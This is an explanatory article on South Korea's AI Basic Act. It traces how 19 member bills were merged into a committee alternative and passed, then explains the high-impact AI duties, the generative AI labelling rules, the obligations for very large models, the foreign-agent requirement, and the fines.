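# South Korea's merged AI bill of November 2024: how 19 bills became the AI Basic Act

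## How did 19 bills become one, and how did it become law?

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. It combines state support for the AI industry with duties for companies that build and use AI. The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the Ministry") administers and enforces it.

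The Act's text came from a committee of the National Assembly, not from the government or any one member of parliament. Members had filed 19 separate AI bills. In November 2024 the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee) replaced all 19 with its own merged bill, which became the Act.

### The route of a Korean bill

The Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026) describes how a member's bill is filed and goes through committee. A member needs ten signatures, including their own, to file a bill. The Speaker sends it to the standing committee that covers the subject. If the bill would create a new statute, the committee normally waits at least 20 days before taking it up. The committee then hears from the sponsor and its own expert staff, holds a general debate and a public hearing (which it may vote to skip),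 and sends the bill to a subcommittee for detailed work. The full committee reads the resulting text article by article and decides by simple majority.

When several bills deal with one subject, the committee can write a committee alternative (*daean*), a new bill that keeps the general purpose of the originals but may completely rewrite their content. The committee's chair becomes the formal sponsor. The originals do not go to the plenary, the sitting of all members, unless 30 members demand it within seven days. Merging 19 bills was a large job, but the procedure was routine. Committees rarely reject a bill outright, and most bills that fail in committee do so because an alternative has replaced them.

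A bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the Judiciary Committee), which reviews the bills of every other committee. It checks whether a bill violates the constitution, conflicts with other laws or contradicts itself, and it tidies the wording. Since September 2021, the National Assembly Act has expressly forbidden it to go further. It can still hold up bills, and Koreans half-jokingly treat it as an upper house, as Asia Business Daily explained in *The Legislation and Judiciary Committee is the 'Senate'*. If it delays a bill for 60 days without good reason, the original committee can ask the Speaker to take the bill to the plenary.

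After the plenary vote, the president has 15 days to promulgate the bill (publish it as law) or send it back. The plenary rarely overturns a committee's decision. The Ministry of Government Legislation says it is hardly an exaggeration to call most bills practically law once their standing committee has passed them. By that reasoning, the most important month for the AI Basic Act was November 2024, when its committee passed the bill.

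### Four years of failed attempts

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) dates the first AI bill to July 2020. Others followed, and in February 2023 legislators merged seven of them into one text. It then stalled, partly because civic groups fought its principle of "permit first, regulate later", under which companies could bring AI technology to market and the state would deal with problems afterwards. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, whom Andrews interviewed for *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, also blamed worries about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and deepfakes.

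The bill expired when the 21st Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024. Of its seven sponsors, only Min Hyung-bae of the Democratic Party won a seat in the next Assembly, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*. The newspaper expected a new bill to take considerable time.

### Who wrote the 19 bills, and how much they shared

New bills arrived almost at once. Ahn Cheol-soo's was the 53rd item of any kind in the 22nd Assembly, to judge by its number. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), lists all the sponsors:

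- **Ruling party, five bills:** Jeong Jeom-sig, Ahn Cheol-soo, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young and Jung Hee-yong, all of the People Power Party.
- **Opposition, twelve bills:** Jo In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hun-gi, Kim Woo-young, Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young and Choi Min-hee.
- **Joint, two bills:** Cho Seung-rae and Lee In-seon.

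Some also had local aims. Jo In-cheol, who represents a district of Gwangju, used the bill to promote the city as a centre for AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*.

*인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터, 참여연대, 2024) is the best guide to what the bills had in common. Four civil-society groups, including the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, issued this opinion on 31 October 2024. They reviewed 11 bills, which they believed were all those then pending. The opinion doesn't cover the other eight, which were either introduced in the three weeks before the merger or missed by the groups.

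Most of the 11 bills defined AI in the same words, as human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and perception in electronic form. Eight of them, three from the ruling party and five from the opposition, had near-identical lists of high-risk areas and gave companies near-identical duties in those areas. All 11 would have put the Ministry in charge. The groups disliked this because they saw the Ministry as a promoter of industry with little interest in rights.

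| Lead sponsor | Camp | High-risk areas | Notice and label for generative AI | National AI committee under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Ruling | Common list | Yes | President |
| Jeong Jeom-sig | Ruling | Common list | Yes | President |
| Jo In-cheol | Opposition | Common list | No | President |
| Kim Sung-won | Ruling | Shorter list | No | Prime minister |
| Min Hyung-bae | Opposition | Common list | Yes | Prime minister |
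| Kwon Chil-seung | Opposition | Left to decree | No | Prime minister |
| Han Min-soo | Opposition | Common list | Yes | Prime minister |
| Hwang Hee | Opposition | Own list | No | None |
| Bae Jun-young | Ruling | Common list | Yes | Prime minister |
| Lee Hun-gi | Opposition | Common list | Yes | President |
| Kim Woo-young | Opposition | Common list | No | President |

Three opposition bills did not follow this pattern. Kwon Chil-seung's was the only one to ban some kinds of AI and penalize offenders. It left the choice of which kinds to ban entirely to a later decree, but wrote broad exceptions into the statute itself. The groups welcomed the idea of a ban but thought it was backwards to draft the bill this way.

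Hwang Hee's "AI responsibility bill" went furthest in protecting individuals. Users of high-risk AI would have had the right to an explanation, to object or refuse, and to demand the relevant records. The bill would also have set separate duties for developers and for the businesses that use their products, and created a body to mediate disputes. The groups still saw a gap, because a person whose welfare claim an AI system assesses may not count as a "user" of that system.

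Kim Woo-young's bill used the common list of risk areas but was the only one to define general-purpose foundation models, the large models that serve as a base for many products. Companies behind high-risk models would have had to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity. The bill also clearly distinguished the provider of an AI product from the organisation that operates it. Yet it revived "permit first, regulate later", as did Kim Sung-won's bill.

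Comparing the 11 bills with the enacted law suggests where the committee got some of its provisions. Article 34's six duties for high-impact AI (systems in listed areas that may seriously affect life, safety or fundamental rights) follow the common core almost item for item. The law divides "AI business operators" into developers and businesses that use AI, as the bills of Ahn, Kwon and Hwang did. Its soft duty to try to assess AI's impact on people's rights had appeared in Lee Hun-gi's bill. Of the rights Hwang listed, only the right to an explanation has an obvious counterpart in the law, as a basic principle in Article 3. The law omits the mediation body.

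Jeong Jeom-sig's bill looks like the Act's closest predecessor among the 11. Its title is nearly identical to the Act's, it was one of only two bills to include an AI safety institute, and it was the only one to combine labels for generative AI with a safety duty.

### From the hearing to promulgation

The Science and ICT Committee held its public hearing on 24 September 2024. On 13 November the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on an AI basic act, and on 21 November the subcommittee passed the merged text, as Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The full committee approved it on 26 November. The vote was unanimous, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The committee also resolved that day not to send the 19 original bills to the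 plenary, as DataGuidance noted in *South Korea*.

The committee vote came thirteen days after the party deal, and outsiders saw little of the text in that time. On the day of the vote, Yoo (2024) wrote in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* that specific details were still undisclosed.

A week later, on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly turned to impeachment. Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024) reported that the crisis had stalled the bill by 11 December. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that day that the procedure was nearly complete and that the Judiciary Committee was the remaining hurdle. The committee took up the bill on 17 December. It normally has to wait five days after receiving a bill, so it could not realistically have started before early December. The crisis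 therefore probably delayed the bill by about two weeks, but it did not change the forecast that the bill would pass by the end of the year.

Members of both parties on the Judiciary Committee wanted the law quickly, but Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports objections at the 17 December meeting. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party criticised Article 4's exemption for defence and national security, because it leaves the limits of the exemption to a presidential enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the statute. Kim feared that this could exclude almost anything from the law, and asked whether the exemption would cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations during martial law. Minister Yoo replied that a basic act should stay basic and that separate laws could deal with defence.

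A copyright official from the culture ministry then asked for a clause requiring generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, also of the Democratic Party, called this unacceptable. Yoo said the government had settled the matter that morning and that the official had bypassed superiors.

Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained that the committee had added Article 40, which lets the Ministry investigate suspected breaches, although the original text had no such power. The four groups' comparison, which covers 11 of the 19 bills, supports this complaint. Three of the 11 let the minister recommend that a company meet its duties, and none punished a company for neglecting its duties on high-risk AI. The merged bill has both the investigation power and fines for defying the orders that follow an investigation. Unless one of the other eight bills contained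 something similar, the committee wrote these provisions itself. A committee alternative may include new provisions, but the public could not have read them in an earlier bill.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill, and its wording seems not to have changed in the final month. The article numbers that members cited on 17 December match those of the Act, and the Act contains none of the changes they asked for. However, DataGuidance's summary of the bill as it stood that day describes the impact assessment for high-impact AI as compulsory, whereas Shin & Kim, writing after the plenary vote, describe a duty to make an effort. The duty may have been softened late, but it is more likely that DataGuidance's summary was imprecise, because the Judiciary Committee has no authority to weaken a duty and the softer version was already in Lee Hun-gi's bill. Small corrections to terms or numbering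 could still have happened, since the rules allow them until the bill goes to the government.

As of the day of that meeting, the plenary vote was scheduled for 30 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. The Assembly voted on 26 December instead, with 260 of 264 members in favour, and the bill reached Choi Sang-mok, the acting president, on 10 January 2025, as Andrews reported. It was promulgated on 21 January as Act No. 20676.

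### What the merged bill contains

The Act has 43 articles in six chapters: general provisions, the governing bodies, technology and industry, ethics and trustworthiness, supplementary provisions, and penalties (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). About a third of the articles are in the chapter on technology and industry, which provides for state support of research, technical standards, training data, small firms and start-ups, skilled workers, exports, AI clusters, test facilities and data centres. The Ministry must draw up a master plan every three years.

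The act gives four bodies a legal basis. The president chairs the National AI Committee, which had already started work in September 2024 and draws most of its members from outside government. The others are an AI Policy Center, an AI Safety Institute and an industry promotion association. The four civil-society groups had warned that this kind of association could turn into a lobby. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls South Korea the first country to combine national strategy, industrial policy and regulation for AI in a single statute.

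The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, again by merging bills, this time nine. The amendment renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee and added support for public-sector AI and vulnerable groups, but it left the disputed regulatory and penalty rules unchanged, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the amendment passed on 31 December 2025, while Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) says 30 December. The earlier date was a Tuesday, which fits the news service MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025), which reported a vote late on a Tuesday. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026.

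## Which AI systems count as high-impact, and what must their operators do?

Under Article 2(4) of the AI Basic Act, an AI system is high-impact if it could seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and it operates in one of ten listed areas. The government can add areas by presidential decree. The table compares the Act with the bill of Jeong Jeom-sig, whose list was typical of the members' bills. It uses the English translation of the Act by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titled *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

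| Area in the Act | Jeong Jeom-sig's bill |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Same |
| Production of drinking water | Supply of drinking water |
| Provision and use of healthcare | Same |
| Development and use of medical devices, including digital ones | Medical devices only |
| Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities | Same |
| Analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigation or arrest | Same |
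| Judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments | Same |
| Main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems | Same |
| Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking eligibility for public services or charging for them | Same |
| Assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school | Absent |
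| Other areas set by decree | Same |

Pupil assessment is the main addition. None of the 11 bills that the four civil-society groups compared in October 2024 included it, and the groups had named education as a gap. It came from either one of the other eight bills or the committee. Digital medical devices were already in Ahn Cheol-soo's bill. Ahn had also listed all biometric data processing, but the committee kept the narrower version, which covers only police work.

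The government does not seem to have used the decree clause so far. The Ministry's January 2026 guidance and a lawyer's column from August both list the same ten areas.

Older statutes, such as the Energy Act and the Traffic Safety Act, set the limits of most of the ten areas. The entry on hiring and loans is not limited in this way and covers any judgment that significantly affects someone's rights and obligations, with hiring and loans only as examples. Much of the later argument about the Act concerns this entry.

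### Why "high-impact"?

Nine of the 11 bills regulated "high-risk-area AI". The four groups preferred "high-risk AI", the term in Kwon Chil-seung's and Hwang Hee's bills, because a system used in a risky area may be harmless. The Act instead uses the term "high-impact AI". Its definition addresses the groups' objection by requiring a serious potential effect as well as a listed area.

Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee who sponsored one of the opposition bills, proposed the term "high-impact" and explained it to reporters two days after the committee vote. According to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee worried that a law about the makers and direct users of AI would overlook the people it affects. Lee gave the example of a celebrity whose voice someone had used to train a voice model. Lee said the two terms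 covered much the same industries and that the difference was philosophical.

The term "high-impact" may come from Canada. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, writes that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, strongly influenced the Korean law, including this term. The two accounts are compatible, but neither comes from the committee, whose other members may have had different reasons. Lee's example also fits the final text badly, because voice cloning is in none of the ten areas and the duties for high-impact AI would not protect the celebrity.

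### Article 33: companies classify their own systems

Before offering an AI product or service, an operator must check whether the system is high-impact. An operator that can't tell may ask the Ministry to confirm. According to the Ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), a company that already considers its system high-impact can start fulfilling the duties without asking for confirmation.

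The Ministry opened an online channel for these requests on the day the Act took effect. It expects companies to do their own review first, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo explained in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). A request includes a description of the product and an outline of the training data. Companies should allow time for the reply in their launch schedules, because it can be slow. A separate help desk gives free advice but does not classify systems. The Ministry's view would not necessarily be final. Expert committees may advise, but the courts would settle a dispute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which describes the draft rules.

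Lee Keun-woo advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they reviewed it. The advice is sensible, but the Act does little to enforce it. According to Shin & Kim's lists, neither the investigation power nor the fines cover Article 33, which requires the review. A company that wrongly classifies its system as ordinary could face action for neglecting the duties in Article 34, but not for a careless review.

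### Article 34: the duties

An operator that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service using it, must:

1. draw up and run a risk management plan;
2. prepare and carry out a plan to explain the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to develop it, as far as this is technically possible;
3. draw up and run a plan to protect users;
4. have people manage and supervise the system;
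5. write and keep documents that show its safety and reliability measures;
6. take any other measures that the National AI Committee decides on.

It must also tell users in advance that the product relies on high-impact AI, a duty that applies to generative AI too.

The statute contains little more than this. The details are in the enforcement decree and the Ministry's guidance. Article 27 of the decree requires operators to publish the main points of their risk, explanation and user-protection plans, along with the name and contact details of the person supervising the system. They can do so on a website or at their premises, and may leave out trade secrets. They must keep evidence of their measures for five years.

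The Ministry's guideline is not binding, and it is fairly lenient. A company can assign risk management to existing staff, although the Ministry recommends keeping them independent of the development team. The company needs to give detailed explanations only for results that materially affect users' rights, and can describe the system in general terms for other results. Human supervision need not be round the clock, as long as someone has the authority to step in immediately when something goes wrong and clear criteria for doing so.

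The rules are also meant to avoid duplicate work. An operator that takes equivalent measures under another law, within limits set by the decree, has complied with Article 34. A business that buys a system can rely on the developer's risk management, explanations and user protection, as long as it doesn't substantially change what the system does. But a business that builds a high-impact system on a general-purpose model takes on the developer's role.

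Buyers depend on developers for information. The decree lets a buyer request the documents it needs to comply, but only requires the developer to make an effort to cooperate. Lee Keun-woo therefore advises companies to include a right to those documents in the purchase contract.

### Article 35: an assessment that operators should try to make

Under Article 35, an operator must "endeavour" to assess in advance how a product or service that uses high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights. The article, reproduced in full in the Ministry's guide to these assessments, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), also requires public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. Shin & Kim therefore told companies that hope to sell to the state to prepare early.

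The four groups had welcomed a similar clause in Lee Hun-gi's bill but thought it was too weak. They wanted assessments to be compulsory, at least for businesses that use high-risk AI, as the National Human Rights Commission had recommended. The January 2026 amendment strengthened the protection of vulnerable groups in these assessments, but DLA Piper still describes the assessments as a duty to make efforts.

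### An example: two hiring tools

Suppose a company sells two AI tools to employers. One corrects spelling mistakes in job applications. The other scores the applicants and ranks them.

The Ministry's guideline on classification has a two-step test. The Ministry issued the guideline on 22 January 2026 and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. The first step considers the area of use, and both tools pass because both play a part in hiring. The employer's industry makes no difference. Lee Keun-woo points out that a car parts maker enters the hiring area when it uses AI to screen applicants.

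The other step is to assess how serious the risk is. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), which analyses the draft version, describes the two main considerations as how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI increases the risk to them. Companies should consider the system's purpose, functions and context, including its benefits and social acceptability, and should not rely entirely on numerical indicators. Lee Keun-woo's account of the test adds how often harm may occur, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person actually intervenes.

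The spelling tool fails this step because, even if it misses a mistake or wrongly "corrects" a word, the recruiter still has the application and must judge it. The ranking tool passes because its ranking can in effect determine who is rejected. Applicants near the bottom may lose their chance of a job before anyone reads their applications.

The employer could object that a human makes the final decision. Lee Keun-woo doubts that this would help if the recruiter merely copies the ranking. A system that gives the recruiter only an "approve" button could even create a record that the human role was a formality. The employer would have a better case if recruiters read the applications themselves and sometimes departed from the ranking.

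The seller of the ranking tool would then have to explain the main criteria behind the scores and outline the training data, among other duties. An employer that bought the tool and left it unchanged could rely on much of this work. It would still need its own supervisor and records, because the decree does not let it rely on the seller for those duties. The employer has these duties only if it counts as an "AI business operator", which is not certain.

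### What the critics asked for, and what they got

The four groups thought the common list of areas was far too short. They wanted the Assembly to consider emotion recognition, immigration control, prosecution, court decisions, elections, communications networks, dangerous machinery, children's products, and military and intelligence uses. The committee added pupil assessment but not the rest of education and vocational training, where the groups were also worried about admissions and the monitoring of cheating. The entry on public bodies, already in most of the bills, may cover some of the other cases. The decree clause lets the government add more without a new statute if it chooses to.

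The merged text did more about the groups' complaint that nobody could tell who a "user" was. They gave the example of a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI, where it was unclear whether the hospital was an operator or a user, and what the patient was. The Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights the product or service seriously affects. The patient clearly fits the second definition. The hospital remains a difficult case because it receives an AI product from the developer and uses it to provide its own service.

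The groups' most serious complaint was that the bills, with the partial exception of Hwang Hee's, ignored the rights of affected people. Article 3(2) of the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the logic and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably feasible. The Act gives them no general right to refuse an AI decision or have a person review it. The Ministry's non-binding guideline tells businesses to set up a procedure for objections, such as review by a human expert, but describes it as a procedure for users. A rejected job applicant therefore has legal status as an affected person and a claim to an explanation, but no clear way to challenge the result under the Act.

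Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues that the Ministry made this problem worse in its detailed rules. In Park's reading, the Act was meant to protect affected people from both developers and the businesses that use their systems. The Ministry's rules instead protect "users" from their suppliers, and those users include businesses further down the supply chain. This narrowed the Act's scope and reduced the burden on companies. The rules also require developers to protect sophisticated business customers, who often have more control over how a system operates in practice. In the hospital example, the developer would have to protect the hospital, and the patient would have less protection.

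The committee's wording made this outcome easy, although Park blames the rulemaking. The committee defined affected people in Article 2, but in Article 34 it required a plan to protect *users*. Park reports that the presidential AI council has since called for amending the Act to correct the flaws.

### The defence exclusion

The Act exempts defence and national security AI, although the four groups had wanted military and intelligence systems on the list of high-risk AI. Kim Yong-min, who attacked the exemption in the Judiciary Committee as too open-ended, also suggested that the Act treat defence AI as high-impact, but Asia Business Daily reports that Minister Yoo Sang-im again pointed to later bills. In the meantime, the Act imposes none of its high-impact duties on an excluded system, however dangerous it may be.

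### Where does the category end?

Ten months after the Act took effect, lawyers still disagreed about some of the most ordinary cases. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports on a public seminar in Seoul on 16 November, where Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee described a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself. Loan assessment is one of the Act's examples of a high-impact use, but the bank could argue that it is not an AI business operator because it provides its customers with loans, not AI.

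The definitions give this argument some support. A developer is someone who develops AI and *provides* it, while the other kind of operator uses a developer's AI to provide an AI product or service. A bank with an in-house system may fit neither definition. It could then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know that AI assessed them are unlikely to contest the result. Kang wanted clearer definitions to rule out this reading, but did not say that such banks are exempt. It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers employers that use hiring tools, although Lee Keun-woo assumes in a column that it does.

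It is also unclear what else the phrase "such as hiring and loan assessments" covers. Lee Keun-woo thinks it could include staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting. Kang considers it an open question whether insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring count as high-impact. Kang asked for rules that let a company predict the answer, not for all of these uses to be included. The Ministry's test is hard to apply when an employee consults an AI score along with other information, because someone has to work out how much the score influenced the decision. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but are not high-impact.

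At the seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service raised the further problem that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are difficult for humans to supervise. A person who checks the work only at the end may be too late to prevent harm, but requiring approval for every step leaves little point in using an agent. Jeong suggested deciding beforehand which actions need approval. Jeong also thought the Act contains too little on how developers and operators share responsibility and on compensation for victims, but wanted the Assembly to study the social and economic effects of any new rule before passing it.

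## What must providers of generative AI and very large models do, and what does a breach cost?

The duties for high-impact AI depend on what a company uses its system for. The AI Basic Act also sets duties for systems that generate content (Article 31), models trained with an enormous amount of computing power (Article 32) and large foreign operators (Article 36). The maximum fine for breaking these rules is low, at 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and for most breaches the Ministry can impose it only after the company has ignored an order.

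### Article 31: notices, labels and realistic fakes

Article 31(1) requires a business to tell users in advance that its product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. Shin & Kim assign this duty to businesses that use AI to provide a product or service. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public can also have this duty, because a company can belong to several of the Act's categories. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the business can give the notice in a contract, a manual or its terms of service, or on the screen.

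Article 31(2) requires both developers that provide generative AI and businesses that offer products built on their models to label the output as AI-generated. For ordinary output, the enforcement decree accepts either a label that people can recognise or a machine-readable mark such as a watermark.

Article 31(3) covers artificial sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from the real thing. Any AI business operator that provides them must disclose that AI made them, in a way that users clearly recognise, so a hidden watermark is not enough. The duty doesn't cover text, so a convincing but invented news article needs only the ordinary label.

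The notice and labelling duties do not apply if the use of AI is already obvious, for example from the product's name, or if the operator uses the AI only for internal work. The Ministry's January 2026 guidelines are also more flexible about output that stays inside a service than about output that people share elsewhere, as Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported.

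People and companies that merely use AI tools have none of these duties. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), which explains the guidelines to media companies, gives three examples:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a developer.
- Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company whose writing service runs on AI models, is a business that uses AI to provide a service.
- Someone who makes content with OpenAI's video generator Sora is only a user.

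An online shop that runs its customer-service chatbot on an outside language model is an operator, but a company whose staff use AI to summarise internal documents is not, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explained in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026).

The public therefore may not see the label. A film company that edits its footage with an AI tool may have no duty to tell the audience. Start-ups raised this gap with the Ministry in April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. People who spread deepfakes are often users too.

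Companies ask about Article 31, which covers transparency, more than any other part of the Act. Of the 461 online questions the Ministry's help desk had received by September 2026, 212 were about transparency, ETNews reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). In July 2026, two members of the Assembly proposed changes, which the reporter Ahn Se-jun described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). Kim Woo-young's bill would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background. Ahn Cheol-soo's would have developers add machine-readable marks and the services built on their models add labels that people can recognise.

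### Article 32: very large models

Article 32 requires operators of AI above a certain size to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, and to set up a system to monitor it and manage safety incidents. They must also submit the results to the Ministry.

The committee left the threshold for very large models to the enforcement decree, which set it at 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations) over a model's entire training. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total.

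According to Shin & Kim, Article 32 applies only to a model that passes the computing-power threshold, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. Their December 2024 summary of the bill mentioned only size, so the other two conditions seem to come from the decree. Both require judgment, so a developer whose model passes the threshold could still argue that Article 32 does not apply.

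The four civil-society groups had asked for a safety duty on general-purpose AI above a set level of risk. Most of the bills they compared regulated only generative AI, and the groups pointed out that the same models could also make predictions and decisions. The committee partly met this request, because its test is based on computing power and applies whatever the model produces. But the threshold is a poor measure of social risk, since a smaller model can also do harm if enough people rely on it.

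The detailed rules were still unfinished in August 2026. BSA's *Korea* (2026), a submission from a software industry association, asked the Ministry to postpone its notice on Article 32 until a review of the whole Act was finished. It also asked the Ministry to define reportable incidents by specific serious harms and to allow more time for reporting them. In the same month, Kim Sung-won proposed a bill to let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, arguing that the current law has too little on such models.

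### Article 36: a domestic agent for foreign operators

A foreign operator with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint an agent there, and report the appointment, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won;
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
- its AI products or services had more than 1 million Korean users a day on average in the last three months of the previous year;
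- it has already received a fine for disobeying an order under the Act.

The agent submits the operator's Article 32 results, asks the Ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helps the operator carry out the high-impact duties. None of these tasks concerns the labels that Article 31 requires, although a foreign chatbot or image generator is more likely to need labels than to meet Article 32's conditions.

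### Did the law leave out ChatGPT and Gemini?

The committee's text covers high-performance foundation models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, although Yoo reported for MLex on the day of the committee vote that the law was expected to exclude them. The exemption in Article 4 is for defence and national security. ChatGPT and Gemini produce text and images, so they fit the definition of generative AI, and their providers must give notice and label the output. Article 32 is aimed at the largest models, and Article 36 at foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google.

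The committee had not disclosed the details when MLex published its report, which may explain the mistake. MLex's source may also have meant something narrower. However powerful a foundation model is, Article 34's six duties for high-impact AI apply only if someone uses it in a listed area. The decree's conditions could also exclude some leading models from Article 32. But Article 31 still applies to models outside both articles.

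### The failed attempt to add training-data lists

Article 31 requires providers to disclose that AI made something, but not whose work the AI was trained on. The Culture Ministry asked the Judiciary Committee for a rule requiring lists of training data, which would have filled part of this gap. Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the ministry's copyright bureau, wanted to add the rule to Article 31 and limit it to generative AI for creative work.

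The request failed at the same meeting. Asia Business Daily reported that Kim Hyun argued the rule was unnecessary because special provisions in other laws already took precedence over the bill. Minister Yoo Sang-im answered that Han Duck-soo, then the acting president, had already settled the matter.

Kim's argument is weak because a clause that gives way to other laws does not itself require developers to disclose their data. It helps authors only if another law does. Yoo did not address the merits. Like the Culture Ministry, the four civil-society groups supported disclosure. In October they had asked for an outline of training data and an account of how companies deal with copyright and personal data. They argued that without this, people would not know that a company had infringed their rights and could not respond.

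The Act requires operators of high-impact AI to include an outline of the training data in their plan to explain its results. An image generator trained on artists' work would not normally fall under that rule. Lee Hun-gi's amendment, one of the bills filed in the summer of 2026, focuses instead on developers' access to data. It would add to the Act the principle that developers may use data for training if it is not personal information.

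### From a suspicion to a fine

Article 40 gives the Ministry the power to carry out a fact-finding investigation. Enforcement normally has four steps:

1. The Ministry finds or suspects a breach, or someone reports one or complains.
2. The Ministry may investigate. Its officials can enter the company's offices and inspect its books and documents.
3. If the company has broken the law, the Ministry may order it to stop or correct the breach.
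4. If the company disobeys, the Ministry can fine it up to 30 million won under Article 43.

This procedure covers the duties on labels, realistic fakes, the safety of very large models and high-impact AI. Article 43 also allows fines without a prior order for two other failures, as the table shows. The table follows the lists in Shin & Kim.

| Failure | Article | Can the Ministry fine it directly? |
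|---|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI | 31(1) | Yes |
| Not appointing a required domestic agent | 36(1) | Yes |
| Disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach | 40(3) | Yes |
| Not labelling generated output | 31(2) | No, only if the company ignores an order |
| Not disclosing a realistic fake | 31(3) | No, only if the company ignores an order |
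| Not assessing or managing the risks of a very large model, or not submitting the results | 32 | No, only if the company ignores an order |
| Neglecting the duties for high-impact AI | 34(1) | No, only if the company ignores an order |

Oddly, a company that leaves a required notice out of its terms of service risks an immediate fine, while one that runs a medical AI system without human supervision first gets a chance to fix the problem. This may be because a missing notice is easy to prove, whereas officials have to judge whether a risk management plan is good enough. But that would not explain the treatment of labels, which are just as easy to check.

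### An example: an image generator without labels

Suppose a Korean company runs an app that makes pictures from written requests. The company tells users in its terms of service that the app runs on generative AI, but it doesn't put a visible label or watermark on the pictures. A user makes a photorealistic picture of a burning factory and posts it online. The factory's owner traces the picture to the app and complains to the Ministry.

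The complaint is enough for the Ministry to investigate. Officials could visit the company and would find two breaches. The app doesn't label its output as Article 31(2) requires, and it doesn't clearly disclose that AI made the realistic pictures, as Article 31(3) requires. The Ministry cannot fine the company for either breach yet, but it can order the company to add labels, which must be clearly recognisable on the realistic pictures.

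The company risks a fine of up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order, no matter how many unlabelled pictures people have already shared. The Act did not require the user who posted the picture to label it, though other laws may apply.

If the company had also failed to tell users that the app runs on AI, the Ministry could fine it for that without an order, unless the use of AI was already obvious. A foreign company with no Korean office would also have to appoint a domestic agent if it were fined for ignoring the order, even if it had been too small to need one before.

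### How the maximum compares with the EU's

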